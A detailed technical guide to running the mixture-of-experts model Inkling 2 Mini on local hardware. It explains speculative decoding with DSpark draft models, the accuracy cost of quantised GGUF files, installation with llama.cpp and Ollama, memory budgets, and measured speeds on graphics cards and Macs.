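| Proposed tokens (k) | a = 0.6 | a = 0.8 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 8.1 |

Longer drafts help only if the acceptance rate is high. At a rate of 0.6, the chance that the first seven proposals are all accepted is below 3 percent, so proposing eight more is almost useless.

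In practice, the acceptance rate varies with the text, and whether one token is accepted isn't independent of the others. A draft model does well on predictable passages, such as the closing lines of a function in a program, and badly where many continuations are plausible. Cheng and colleagues note that the main model accepts more proposals in code than in open-ended chat. The formula is therefore better for showing how the gain depends on a and k than for predicting the speed of a particular task.

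The number of tokens per step isn't the same as the increase in speed, because a step now also includes drafting. Cheng and colleagues express the average time per token as:

> time per token = (drafting time + checking time) ÷ tokens gained per step

For a single request on a dense model, checking the proposed tokens takes about as long as generating one ordinary token, because the engine reads the same weights either way and the processor has plenty of unused computing power for the extra tokens. *Adaptive Verification in vLLM* (vLLM, 2026) describes the extra work as taking almost no additional time in this case. On a server handling 256 requests at once, the proposed tokens compete with other users' tokens for the processor, and every rejected token wastes computing power that another request could have used.

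### Why the gain is smaller in a mixture of experts

In a mixture of experts, checking several tokens together requires reading more experts from memory, because each token may need different ones. To check seven proposed tokens, the Mini processes eight, including the last token already in the text. If each token's 8 experts were chosen at random from the layer's 128, each expert would have a 40 percent chance of being needed by at least one of the eight tokens, and the engine would have to read about 52 experts per layer.

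This is 6.5 times as many experts as for one token, so the expert data rises from 1.8 GB to about 11.9 GB. The engine still reads the shared weights only once per layer application, which takes 4.7 GB. Checking eight tokens therefore means reading about 16.6 GB, or 2.5 times as much as for writing one token. With an acceptance rate of 0.8, the step produces 4.2 tokens on average, so generation is only about 1.6 times as fast as plain decoding.

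The table repeats this calculation for different draft lengths. It leaves out the drafting time and the KV cache.

| Proposed tokens | Experts read per layer | Data read, compared with one token | Gain at a = 0.6 | Gain at a = 0.8 | Gain at a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 7 | 52 | 2.5 times | 1.0 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 15 | 82 | 3.6 times | 0.7 times | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |

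With an acceptance rate of 0.6, seven proposals give no speedup, and 15 make the model slower than it would be without a draft model. Three would be a better choice. A dense model would run faster with any of these settings, as long as drafting took little time.

Random selection is a pessimistic assumption. Neighbouring tokens often belong to the same subject or piece of code, so their experts are likely to overlap more than they would by chance, and the engine then reads fewer of them. The Mini's 16-bit shared weights also make speculative decoding more useful. They are the largest part of the data for one token, and speculative decoding spreads the time spent reading them over several tokens. Compressing them to four bits would speed up plain decoding, but the draft model would then add less speed.

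Gains were similar for another model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5 Lightning. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* (2026), Nvidia tested it on a DGX Spark with 64 GB of memory, using three proposals per step. On programming problems, speed rose from 73.4 to 126.9 tokens per second, a gain of 73 percent. On two sets of prompts from another benchmark, SpeedBench, the gains were 48 and 45 percent. Three proposals per step could at most have quadrupled the speed. Nemotron's files take about 21 GB, but at 73.4 tokens per second the machine can't have read more than 3.7 GB per token, so this model must also use only a small part of its weights at a time.

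### How DSpark writes a draft

The Mini comes with a DSpark draft model, a type unrelated to Nvidia's DGX Spark despite the similar name. Cheng and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced the design in July 2026. They published their training code and the draft models for two of DeepSeek's language models, and other companies have since adopted the design.

DSpark combines two older ways of drafting. Some draft models propose tokens one after another, basing each on the earlier ones. Seven proposals take seven times as long as one, so these models have to be very small or write short drafts. Others predict all the tokens at once, which is faster, but they choose each token without taking into account the one chosen before it. If the text could continue with "of course" or "no problem", such a model may propose "of problem". The main model will reject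 the second word, and the engine will then discard the rest of the draft.

The larger part of DSpark, based on an earlier draft model called DFlash, scores every possible token at each position in a single parallel pass. A much smaller part, the Markov head, then chooses the tokens from left to right, first adjusting the scores at each position based on the previous token. For example, after choosing "of", it raises the score of "course" and lowers that of "problem".

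In principle, the Markov head needs a score for every pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, as in Qwen3-8B, a complete table would have 23 billion entries, almost as many as the Mini has weights. Cheng and colleagues approximate it with two narrow tables, each with 256 numbers per token. Together the two tables hold about 78 million numbers, and looking up a pair takes very little time.

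The draft model also receives internal results that the main model has already computed for the text, so it doesn't have to process the context from scratch. It shares the main model's tables for converting tokens to numbers and back, which helps explain why Hugging Face describes the memory use of the Mini's draft model as small.

In tests on three Qwen3 models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, DSpark had 27 to 31 percent more tokens accepted per step than Eagle3, which drafts tokens one after another, and 16 to 18 percent more than DFlash alone. These models are dense, so the figures don't account for the extra time needed to read more experts.

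A later paper, *Wavefront* (2026), concludes that draft models should have a smaller parallel part and a stronger correcting part. In its experiment with Qwen3-8B and 15-token drafts, the correcting part, a Markov head, changed the parallel part's first choice at 61 to 64 percent of positions. The share rose from about a third at the first position to nearly four fifths at the last ones, where the parallel part has the least information about the preceding words. The Mini's draft is only seven tokens long, so its Markov head may have less to correct.

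A draft model works best when it closely imitates the main model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek first trained its draft model with the main model's weights fixed, then kept training it while the main model was still changing, so that the two stayed aligned. Fine-tuning the Mini at home without retraining its draft model may therefore cause the main model to reject more of the draft's proposals, which would reduce the speed.

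DSpark can also shorten its drafts. A component called the confidence head estimates the probability that each proposal will pass the check if all the earlier ones do. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that every proposal up to a given position will pass. If the estimates for four proposals are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the chance that all four pass is about 20 percent, and the engine may skip checking the fourth.

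Cheng and colleagues designed this mainly for busy servers, where unnecessary checks slow down other users. In DeepSeek's own service, each user of the smaller of its two models got replies 60 to 85 percent faster with DSpark than with the previous method, with the same total output. A home machine has no other users to slow down, but a shorter draft still reduces the data that a mixture of experts has to read. On the estimates above, reducing a draft from seven proposals to three cuts the data for the check from 16.6 GB to 11.4 GB. The vLLM engine can now choose the draft length at each step. EXO Labs reported raising the Mini's speed on a Mac Studio from 30 to 210 tokens per second within about a day. It named adaptive drafting with DSpark as one of the changes, along with code written specifically for the Mini's architecture.

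## Versions for other systems and what smaller files cost in accuracy

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini in one version, a 20 GB set of files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The engines vLLM and SGLang can load those files directly, but people mostly run these engines on Linux with Nvidia hardware. For other systems, developers have converted the files, usually to GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp and programs built on it.

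ggml-org, the group that maintains llama.cpp, posted a GGUF conversion on release day, and the publisher AtomicChat offers another, according to Local Model Watch's *Inkling 2 MiniのGGUF版が公開、1Mコンテキスト対応のMoEマルチモーダルモデル* (2026). Unsloth offers the widest choice of sizes. Ollama has a standard 20 GB build as well as its MLX build for Macs.

| Version | Size | Format | Engine | Suitable systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
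| Official files | about 20 GB | NVFP4 and MXFP8 experts | vLLM, SGLang | Linux with recent Nvidia hardware, including the DGX Spark |
| Ollama, standard | 20 GB | official precision | Ollama | Windows, Linux, Macs with 32 GB |
| Ollama, MLX | 20 GB | NVFP4 | Ollama | Macs with 32 GB |
| ggml-org | about 15 GB (estimate for a 4-bit file) | GGUF | llama.cpp | Windows, Linux, Macs |
| Unsloth, compressed | 7.76 to 17.63 GB | GGUF | llama.cpp, Unsloth Desktop | Nvidia and AMD cards, Macs with less than 32 GB |
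| Unsloth, "lossless" | 24 GB | GGUF | llama.cpp, Unsloth Desktop | machines with more than 24 GB in total |
| Community INT4 | at least 13 GB (estimate) | 4-bit integers | vLLM with a patch | older Nvidia cards such as the RTX 3090 |
| Community oQ4e | 18 to 20 GB in use | 4-bit | oMLX | Macs |

The ggml-org estimate assumes its 4-bit file uses IQ4_NL, a format with 4.5 bits per weight. The oMLX figures come from RigBase's *Apple M3 Max 40-core 128GB (oMLX oQ4e + MTP)* (2026), which also records peak memory use of 22.45 GB. That is close to the default graphics memory limit of a 32 GB Mac, so a 4-bit version may not need much less memory than the official files.

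The INT4 version exists because the RTX 3090, a card from 2020, has no circuits for calculating with 4-bit floating-point numbers. The user Tech2wild converted the weights to 4-bit integers, and the card calculates with 16-bit numbers. The conversion rounds some values, because integers are evenly spaced and the NVFP4 magnitudes are not. If the largest value in a block is 6 and the integer steps run from 0 to 7, each step is about 0.86, so a stored 0.5 becomes 0.86.

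Some developers have retrained the model to write less. The developer ukisai's Swift Inkling 2 Mini is available as GGUF files for graphics cards with 12 GB or more, according to Local Model Watch's *「Swift-Inkling-2-GSQ-RCO-GGUF」テキスト生成モデル* (2026). Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026) reports that a similar variant used 43.1 percent fewer reasoning tokens at a high effort setting, with no loss of average accuracy on nine benchmarks. At low effort it used 26.4 percent fewer and kept 95.6 percent of the accuracy. Both results are the company's own measurements. Retraining shortens the wait for an answer but doesn't shrink the files, so a user can combine it with quantisation, as ukisai did.

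### Why engines needed new code

A GGUF file contains the weights and a description of the model. The engine needs code that turns this description into a sequence of calculations. For most language models, this code runs each stored layer once, in order, but for the Mini it also has to carry out the loop.

The KV cache needs a change too. Engines usually reserve space for one set of keys and values per stored layer, which would be 24 sets here, but the Mini needs 48, one for every pass through a layer. With only 24, the third pass would overwrite the keys and values from the first two, and later tokens would read the wrong ones. An engine that ignored the loop altogether could still produce text, but the lab didn't train the model to run that way.

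The scales of the experts require separate support. The 8-bit scale of an NVFP4 block can't be smaller than about 0.002. If the largest weight in a block is 0.006, its scale should be 0.001, because the largest 4-bit magnitude is 6. NVFP4 solves this with another scale that covers many blocks, and in the Mini each expert has its own. With an expert scale of 1/2,048, the block's scale becomes about 2, which the format can store easily. To recover a weight, the engine then multiplies three numbers:

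> weight = 4-bit value × block scale × expert scale

An engine that left out the last factor would make this expert's weights 2,048 times too large. Code written for a single scale per layer would apply the wrong factor to most of the 128 experts.

### Installing llama.cpp

At the release, the ordinary version of llama.cpp lacked this code. Unsloth told early users to install its own ready-made build of the engine, or to compile llama.cpp with a pull request, which is a proposed change that the maintainers have not yet accepted. Compiling took these steps:

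1. Install Git, CMake and a C++ compiler, plus Nvidia's CUDA toolkit for an Nvidia card.
2. Download the llama.cpp source code and add the change with `git fetch origin pull/32187/head:inkling2`.
3. Switch to it with `git checkout inkling2`.
4. Compile with the option `-DGGML_CUDA=ON` for Nvidia. On a Mac, the option is `-DGGML_CUDA=OFF`, and llama.cpp uses Metal, Apple's graphics interface.
5. Download a GGUF file and start `llama-server`, which opens a chat page in the browser. Image input also needs the separate encoder file.

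Unsloth Desktop, an application for macOS, Windows and Linux, offered the same model without any compiling.

The main version of llama.cpp appears to have gained support within about a day. By 21 November, RigBase had listed a speed for the Mini, measured on Windows with build b12600. Regular llama.cpp builds use this numbering, and the measurement comes from a report on the project's issue tracker.

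A copy of llama.cpp from launch week is worth updating because ggml, the library it uses for arithmetic, has improved since then. Local Model Watch's *ggml v1.1.0リリース* (2026) reports that version 1.1.0, released on 25 November, extended NVFP4 support and made ggml run faster on AMD and Apple graphics processors. Version 1.2.0 followed on 4 December with support for NVFP4 and 8-bit scales, according to Local Model Watch's *ggml v1.2.0リリース* (2026).

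Unsloth's *Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF* page now lists two commands for installing and running the model on Windows. The first, `winget install llama.cpp`, installs llama.cpp. The second, `llama serve -hf unsloth/Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF:UD-Q4_K_M`, downloads one of the 4-bit files and starts the server. The page also has a one-line installer for macOS and Linux, and links for opening the files in the desktop applications LM Studio and Jan.

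### How Unsloth measured the loss

Unsloth compared its compressed files with its 24 GB file, UD-Q8_K_XL, using text from seven domains and the same llama.cpp settings throughout. In this kind of comparison, both versions process the same text, and the tester records the probabilities each assigns to the next token at every position. Unsloth reports two measures.

Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which both versions give the highest probability to the same token. It doesn't measure how much probability each version gives its top token or how it ranks the others.

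Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KLD, compares all the probabilities. If P(t) is the reference's probability for token t and Q(t) is the compressed version's, then:

> KLD = sum over all tokens t of P(t) × ln(P(t) ÷ Q(t))

The result is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the reference gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a compressed file gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.108, −0.081 and 0, so the KLD is about 0.027. The top token is the same in both, so this position counts as full agreement. Mean KLD is the average over all positions in the test.

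The table shows Unsloth's results. The bits per weight are the file size divided by the number of weights.

| File | Size | Average bits per weight | Mean KLD | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD-Q4_K_XL | 17.63 GB | 5.3 | 0.0107 | 98.0% |
| UD-Q4_K_M | 16.61 GB | 5.0 | 0.0108 | 97.9% |
| UD-IQ4_XS | 15.73 GB | 4.8 | 0.0109 | 97.7% |
| UD-Q3_K_XL | 13.63 GB | 4.1 | 0.0174 | 96.3% |
| UD-IQ3_XXS | 11.66 GB | 3.5 | 0.0269 | 94.7% |
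| UD-Q2_K_XL | 9.14 GB | 2.8 | 0.0595 | 91.6% |
| UD-IQ2_XXS | 8.49 GB | 2.6 | 0.0726 | 90.6% |
| UD-IQ1_M | 8.02 GB | 2.4 | 0.0867 | 90.2% |
| UD-IQ1_S | 7.76 GB | 2.4 | 0.0911 | 89.4% |

The digit in each name is the nominal number of bits per weight. Even the "1-bit" files average 2.4 bits per weight, because some parts of the model are stored at higher precision. UD stands for Unsloth Dynamic, the company's method for deciding how many bits each part gets.

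The three 4-bit files are almost equally accurate. Unsloth recommends the largest, but UD-IQ4_XS is 1.9 GB smaller and has nearly the same KLD, so it is the better choice when memory is short. Below 4 bits, accuracy falls more for each gigabyte saved. Going from UD-IQ4_XS to UD-IQ3_XXS saves 4.1 GB and multiplies the KLD by 2.5. The smallest files lose too much accuracy for the memory they save, since UD-IQ1_S is only 1.4 GB smaller than UD-Q2_K_XL and has a KLD about 50 percent higher.

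### Why the "lossless" file is larger than the original

UD-Q8_K_XL takes 24 GB because it stores the official MXFP8 weights in BF16. BF16 can represent every MXFP8 value, so the conversion is exact and the model produces the same answers. The file is useful because llama.cpp can read it, but it needs about 4 GB more memory than the official files and requires reading slightly more data for each token.

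The recommended 17.63 GB file stores those weights in Q8_0, an 8-bit format whose values are evenly spaced. MXFP8 values are closer together near zero, so some weights change slightly in the conversion. Storing them in 8 bits instead of BF16 saves about 3.8 GB, based on the size estimates for the official files. The remaining 2 GB or so of savings probably comes mostly from compressing the weights outside the experts.

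RigBase labels the reference in Unsloth's test "BF16", which could suggest a full 16-bit original. No such version of the Mini exists.

### What a 98 percent agreement means over a long reply

A 2 percent disagreement rate per token adds up over a reply. If the two versions agree on the top token with probability p at each position, independently of the other positions, they agree at all of the first n positions with probability p^n. For UD-Q4_K_XL, this probability falls to about half after 34 tokens, roughly two sentences, and to 13 percent after 100. For UD-IQ2_XXS, it falls to half after seven tokens. Once the two versions produce different tokens, they continue from different texts, and their replies can move further apart.

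Long tasks use far more tokens than this. In Caveman's test, the original Mini wrote 336,715 tokens while building a small web game and converting it to 3D. Over that many tokens, the preferred token would differ about 6,700 times at 98.0 percent agreement and about 31,700 times at 90.6 percent.

Most of these differences are probably harmless. Compression changes the top token most easily where the reference model gives two options nearly equal probability, such as "big" and "large" or two names for a variable. Where only one token makes sense, such as the closing bracket of an expression, the reference model usually gives it a very high probability, so a small error doesn't change which token ranks first.

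With Unsloth's recommended settings, the uncompressed model will also normally give two different texts when asked the same question twice, and both may be correct. The settings are a temperature of 1.0 and no filtering of unlikely tokens, so the engine draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two draws agree with a probability of 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54 percent.

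Some differences matter, such as a wrong digit or "<" in place of "<=" in a program. If one changed token in a thousand caused a mistake, the game-building task would contain about 7 additional mistakes with the 17.63 GB file and 32 with the 8.49 GB file. That rate is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. The model may correct some of its mistakes, particularly if it can run the program and read the error messages.

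Agreement therefore shouldn't be read as a score for ability. A file with 81 percent agreement could solve nearly as many problems as the original, or far fewer, depending on which tokens changed. Unsloth itself treated agreement as a score for ability when it wrote that "only ~18% degradation is seen" for a 2-bit file of a first-generation Inkling model with 81 percent agreement.

### What the comparison leaves out

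The most important missing measurement is success on whole tasks, such as how much of the official files' DeepSWE score a 3-bit file would keep. Unsloth has tested its compression method on other models with MMLU, a set of exam questions, and Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, but its comparison for the Mini covers only token probabilities.

Long programming tasks can depend on a few decisions. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) describes an independent test of real coding work in which the Mini read the code but edited no files. It ranked below Qwen3.8 27B, although it beats that model on most published coding benchmarks. Choosing between calling an editing tool and ending the task may take only a handful of tokens, which hardly affect an average over thousands of positions. A compressed file could therefore have 98 percent agreement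 and still finish fewer tasks. The Mini's failure to edit isn't evidence against compression, since the official files may behave the same way.

Compression could also change the length of the chain of thought. If the compressed model needs twice as many tokens to reach the right answer, a laptop user waits about twice as long for it. The test wouldn't detect this because both versions process the same text.

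The test also cannot detect mistakes in llama.cpp itself, because both the reference and the compressed files run in that engine. An error in its code for the loop would affect both and mostly cancel out in the comparison. Checking for such errors would require comparing the results with those from the official files in another engine, such as vLLM.

### 16 GB or 32 GB

Thinking Machines Lab asks for 32 GB of memory on a Mac to run its official 20 GB version of the Mini. Unsloth says that the Mini can run on 16 GB, but that figure fits its 3-bit files, for which it lists 13 to 15 GB. It lists 17 to 18 GB for its 4-bit files, so a 16 GB machine can't hold the 4-bit file that Unsloth recommends.

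Unsloth also uses a 32,768-token context in its example and advises reducing it if memory runs short, whereas the lab doesn't tie its requirement to a particular context length.

The next table applies the earlier estimates to smaller machines. It assumes 1 GB for the engine's workspace and a cache with eight global passes that stores each number in two bytes. For the graphics card, it also sets aside 1 GB for the display. Image input would take another 0.6 GB.

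| Machine and graphics limit | File | Same top token | Estimated context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB Mac, two-thirds (11.5 GB) | UD-Q2_K_XL, 9.14 GB | 91.6% | about 35,000 tokens |
| 16 GB Mac, three-quarters (12.9 GB) | UD-IQ3_XXS, 11.66 GB | 94.7% | under 2,000 tokens |
| PC with a 16 GB card (17.2 GB) | UD-Q3_K_XL, 13.63 GB | 96.3% | about 42,000 tokens |
| 24 GB Mac, two-thirds (17.2 GB) | UD-IQ4_XS, 15.73 GB | 97.7% | about 8,000 tokens |
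| 24 GB Mac, three-quarters (19.3 GB) | UD-IQ4_XS, 15.73 GB | 97.7% | about 74,000 tokens |
| 32 GB Mac, two-thirds (22.9 GB) | official files, 20 GB | original | about 50,000 tokens |

Unsloth's claim holds better for a PC than for a Mac. A 16 GB graphics card can hold a 3-bit file with a useful context, while a 16 GB Mac needs a 2-bit file to reach the 32,768 tokens in Unsloth's example. The 2-bit file's most likely token differs from the reference's at about one position in twelve. A 24 GB Mac is a reasonable compromise if its graphics memory limit is high enough.

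If a file is too large for a PC's graphics card, the llama.cpp option `--n-gpu-layers` sets how many layers go on the card. Splitting the model slows the Mini more than it slows most models if some of the looped layers end up in main memory, because those layers run three times per token.

### Speeds on separate graphics cards

RigBase has collected speeds for four setups with ordinary graphics cards, all measured with one request at a time. Its *Can 2x RTX 3090 run Inkling 2 Mini?* (2026) gives the details for the pair of RTX 3090s.

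| Hardware | File | Engine | Draft model | Decode, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 9070 XT, 16 GB | 3-bit IQ3_XXS, 11.7 GB | llama.cpp b12600 on Windows | no | 20.8 |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | exact copy, 22.9 GB | Xolotl | no | 57 |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | mixed, about 4 bits for experts, 13.93 GB | Xolotl | no | 59.7 |
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | near-exact GGUF ("Q6K-dense") | patched llama.cpp | no | 152 |
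| Two RTX 3090s, 48 GB | INT4 | patched vLLM | DSpark | 119 and 136.6 |
| Two RTX 3090s, direct link off | INT4 | patched vLLM | DSpark | 100.5 |
| Two RTX 3090s | INT4 | patched vLLM | no | 89.8 |

The RTX 3090 was more than twice as fast as the RTX 4090, even though the 4090 is newer and has slightly more memory bandwidth (about 1,008 GB/s against 936 GB/s). The ranking must therefore depend mainly on the files and the engines rather than the hardware.

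The two RTX 4090 results support this. The smaller file takes up 39 percent less space than the exact copy but was only 5 percent faster. If reading weights from memory had set the pace, the gain should have been much larger. By the estimate of 6.5 GB per token, even the exact copy has a ceiling of about 155 tokens per second on this card, so the engine reached little more than a third of it. (The smaller file also has its refusals removed, which has no obvious effect on speed.)

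The single RTX 3090 came much closer to its estimated speed ceiling. The name "Q6K-dense" suggests that the weights outside the experts are in Q6_K, a format with about 6.6 bits per weight. That would reduce the estimated data read per token from 6.5 GB to about 3.8 GB and raise the card's ceiling from 144 to roughly 250 tokens per second. The measured 152 tokens per second is about 60 percent of that higher ceiling.

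The RX 9070 XT result reflects launch-day software more than the speed of AMD cards. On the same card and in the same 3-bit format, the dense Qwen3.8 27B reached 25.6 tokens per second, although it uses five times as many weights per token as the Mini. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, reached 142. The Mini should have been much closer to the second figure, so inefficient llama.cpp code for the new architecture probably took up most of the time. The measurement predates both ggml updates. Prefill was also slow, at 403 tokens per second. At that rate, an 8,000-token prompt would take about 20 seconds to process, compared with about seven on the RTX 4090.

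Adding a second RTX 3090 brings more memory, but not necessarily more speed. In this setup, each card holds part of every layer, so the two must exchange results during all 48 layer applications for each token. Turning off the direct link between the cards reduced the speed to 100.5 tokens per second. DSpark raised the speed from 89.8 to between 119 and 136.6 tokens per second, a gain of 33 to 52 percent. This is a little below the 60 percent estimated earlier for seven proposals and an acceptance rate of 0.8. Botmonster Tech reports about 200 tokens per second for two RTX 3090s. If its test was mostly code, which suits the draft model, that could explain part of the gap.

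## Running it on a Mac

On a Mac with 32 GB of memory, the simplest way to run Inkling 2 Mini is Ollama, which downloads and loads the model and provides a chat in the terminal. Coding agents can use the same installation. The fastest speeds Mac users have published come from a different engine, oMLX.

### From download to first reply

1. Install Ollama from its website and open it.
2. Open the Terminal app and enter `ollama run inkling-2-mini:26b-a5b-nvfp4`. The part after the colon selects the MLX build that Ollama offers for Macs. Without it, Ollama downloads its standard build.
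3. Wait for the 20 GB download, which takes about 27 minutes at 100 megabits per second.
4. Type a question. The first reply takes a little longer than later ones because Ollama has to copy the weights into memory.

Entering `/bye` ends the chat. The command `ollama ps` lists the loaded model, its memory use and whether it runs on the graphics processor. Adding `--verbose` to the `run` command makes Ollama print the prefill and decode speeds after each reply. Comparing these speeds is a good way to choose between the two builds, since nobody appears to have published a comparison.

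The oMLX engine is also built on MLX, and its users have shared a 4-bit file called Inkling-2-Mini-oQ4e-mtp. The engine's Lightning MTP setting turns on speculative decoding. Ollama doesn't advertise a draft model for either of its builds, so it may run more slowly.

### Connecting a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that lets a model work on a project's files. It sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as ones for reading files or running commands. When the model outputs a tool call, the agent executes it, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

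Ollama can start several agents with the Mini already connected. The command `ollama launch claude --model inkling-2-mini` opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Mini in place of Anthropic's models. Replacing `claude` with `opencode` opens OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Using `hermes` or `openclaw` instead opens Hermes Agent or OpenClaw, which are personal assistants.

Other agents can connect to the model through a local server. The `llama serve` command on Unsloth's download page starts one that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, which many agents support. In Unsloth's own program, `unsloth run` does the same and prints the address and key to enter in the agent's settings. The llama.cpp example in Unsloth's guide uses the address 127.0.0.1, which refers to the machine itself, so other computers on the network cannot reach the model.

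An agent's instructions and tool descriptions alone can take up more than 10,000 tokens. If the context limit is too low, the engine may cut off the beginning of the text, where the instructions are. In Ollama, `OLLAMA_CONTEXT_LENGTH=32768` sets the limit to 32,768 tokens, the same as in Unsloth's example.

In *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026) describes using a local model this way every day. He made Qwen3.8-Flash-Next the default in Hermes Agent and ran local models in OpenAI's Codex app, sometimes to assist the hosted GPT-6 Astra. His review predates Inkling 2 Mini, and his Mac had 256 GB of memory, eight times the lab's minimum for that model. The review shows that local agent software works well on a fast machine, but not how well it would run on a 32 GB laptop.

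### What to reduce if memory runs short

When a Mac runs out of memory, replies suddenly slow down and the memory pressure graph in Activity Monitor turns yellow or red. A 32 GB Mac has little to spare, because even the 4-bit oMLX file comes close to the default graphics limit. The easiest savings come first in this list:

- Close other programs, especially browsers with many tabs.
- Lower the context limit, which is `--ctx-size` in llama.cpp. By the earlier estimate, going from 131,072 tokens to 32,768 frees about 3.3 GB.
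- Handle one request at a time, with `--parallel 1` in llama.cpp, so that the engine keeps only one KV cache.
- Leave out the image encoder, which saves about 0.6 GB.
- Switch to a smaller file. Unsloth's UD-Q4_K_XL is about 2.4 GB smaller than the official files and UD-IQ4_XS about 4.3 GB smaller, with a small loss of accuracy.
- Raise the graphics limit. The command `sudo sysctl iogpu.wired_limit_mb=26624` sets it to 26 GiB, which leaves 6 GiB for everything else. The setting lasts until the next restart.

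Unsloth also suggests lowering `--n-gpu-layers`, but this helps only on a PC. On a Mac, the layers stay in the same memory, and the slower CPU runs them.

A prompt can take more memory than its estimated cache size. RigBase lists two oMLX runs on an M3 Max, which peaked at 18.0 GB with a 1,024-token prompt and 19.7 GB with a 4,096-token prompt. The increase is about 550,000 bytes per additional token, compared with 200,000 bytes in the highest cache estimate. Most of it is therefore probably temporary workspace for prefill, and the 1 GB assumed for that workspace in the earlier context tables may be too little for oMLX.

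### Published speeds

The highest Mac speeds come from EXO Labs, which posted them on X on release day. EXO Labs had worked with Thinking Machines Lab to make the Mini fast on local machines, so both companies had an interest in a good result. According to RigBase, the posts leave out which file was used, the context length and any public software version. The other speeds come from users, most of whom uploaded them to oMLX's public benchmark site.

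| Who measured | Mac | Bandwidth | File | Engine | Context, tokens | Draft model | Decode, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXO Labs | M5 Ultra Mac Studio, 96 GB | about 1,228 GB/s | not stated | EXO's own, unreleased | not stated | DSpark | 210 |
| EXO Labs | M5 Max MacBook Pro, 48 GB | 614 GB/s | not stated | probably the same | not stated | probably DSpark | 125 |
| User | M5 Ultra Mac Studio, 96 GB | about 1,228 GB/s | 8-bit oQ8e | oMLX 0.8.1 | 4,000 | yes | 83.4 |
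| User | M5 Ultra Mac Studio, 96 GB | about 1,228 GB/s | 8-bit oQ8e | oMLX 0.8.1 | 32,000 | yes | 56.2 |
| User | M3 Max, 128 GB | 400 GB/s | 4-bit oQ4e | oMLX 0.8.4 | 4,096 | yes | 74.5 |
| User | M3 Max, 128 GB | 400 GB/s | 4-bit oQ4e | oMLX 0.8.4 | 1,024 | yes | 59.5 |
| User | M4 Pro, 48 GB | 273 GB/s | 4-bit oQ4e | oMLX | 1,000 | yes | 40.6 |
| User | M5 Pro Mac mini, 64 GB | 307 GB/s | 4-bit IQ4_NL | llama.cpp | 512 | no | 29.95 |

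Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) confirms the bandwidth of the M5 Max. The value for the M5 Ultra is based on the assumption that it combines two Max chips, as earlier Ultra chips did. The other values are Apple's specifications.

The next table compares each speed with the maximum speed for plain decoding, which is the bandwidth divided by the data read per token. The maximums are based on an assumed 4.5 bits for every weight in the 4-bit files and 8.5 bits in the 8-bit file. EXO's file is unknown, so its results appear twice, once for the official files and once for a file with 4.5 bits for every weight.

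| Result | Data per token | Ceiling, tokens/s | Speed as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXO, M5 Ultra, official files | 6.5 GB | 189 | 111% |
| EXO, M5 Ultra, 4-bit file | 3.0 GB | 404 | 52% |
| EXO, M5 Max, official files | 6.5 GB | 94 | 133% |
| EXO, M5 Max, 4-bit file | 3.0 GB | 202 | 62% |
| User, M5 Ultra, 4,000 tokens | 5.7 GB | 214 | 39% |
| User, M5 Ultra, 32,000 tokens | 6.3 GB with the cache | 194 | 29% |
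| User, M3 Max, 4,096 tokens | 3.0 GB | 132 | 57% |
| User, M3 Max, 1,024 tokens | 3.0 GB | 132 | 45% |
| User, M4 Pro | 3.0 GB | 90 | 45% |
| User, M5 Pro | 3.0 GB | 101 | 30% |

A draft model can raise the speed above 100 percent of the bandwidth limit, so EXO's figures are possible even with the official files. If EXO's engine used 60 percent of the bandwidth, drafting would have to multiply the speed by about 1.9 on the M5 Ultra and 2.2 on the M5 Max. By the earlier estimates, the main model would have to accept nearly 90 percent of the proposals, which is plausible only for predictable text such as code. With a 4-bit file, the speedup needed from drafting would be much smaller.

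The M3 Max probably came closer to its limit than the table shows. A file with 4.5 bits per weight would take 14.9 GB, but the engine's memory use peaked at 18.0 GB even with a short prompt. Some weights may therefore be stored at more than 4.5 bits, which would lower the limit.

### Why EXO's figures are higher

On the M5 Ultra, EXO reported 2.5 times the user's decode speed at 4,000 tokens, but its prefill was only 12 percent faster, at 3,620 tokens per second against 3,225. The two machines therefore seem to be about equally fast, and the decode gap must come from something that affects decode much more than prefill.

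File size could explain part of the gap. The user's 8-bit file requires reading 5.7 GB per token, almost twice as much as a 4-bit file. At full bandwidth, that reading takes less than 5 of the 12 milliseconds spent on each token, so a 4-bit file would raise the speed from 83.4 to only about 100 tokens per second. The speed would reach about 158 if reading the weights took up all the time. The RTX 4090 results also suggest that file size has a small effect.

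Context length explains little of the difference between the user's speed and EXO's. The user's speed fell by a third as the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, so each additional thousand tokens of context added about 0.2 milliseconds to the time taken to generate a token. Even if EXO used a prompt of a few words, matching it would raise the user's speed only from 83 to about 90 tokens per second.

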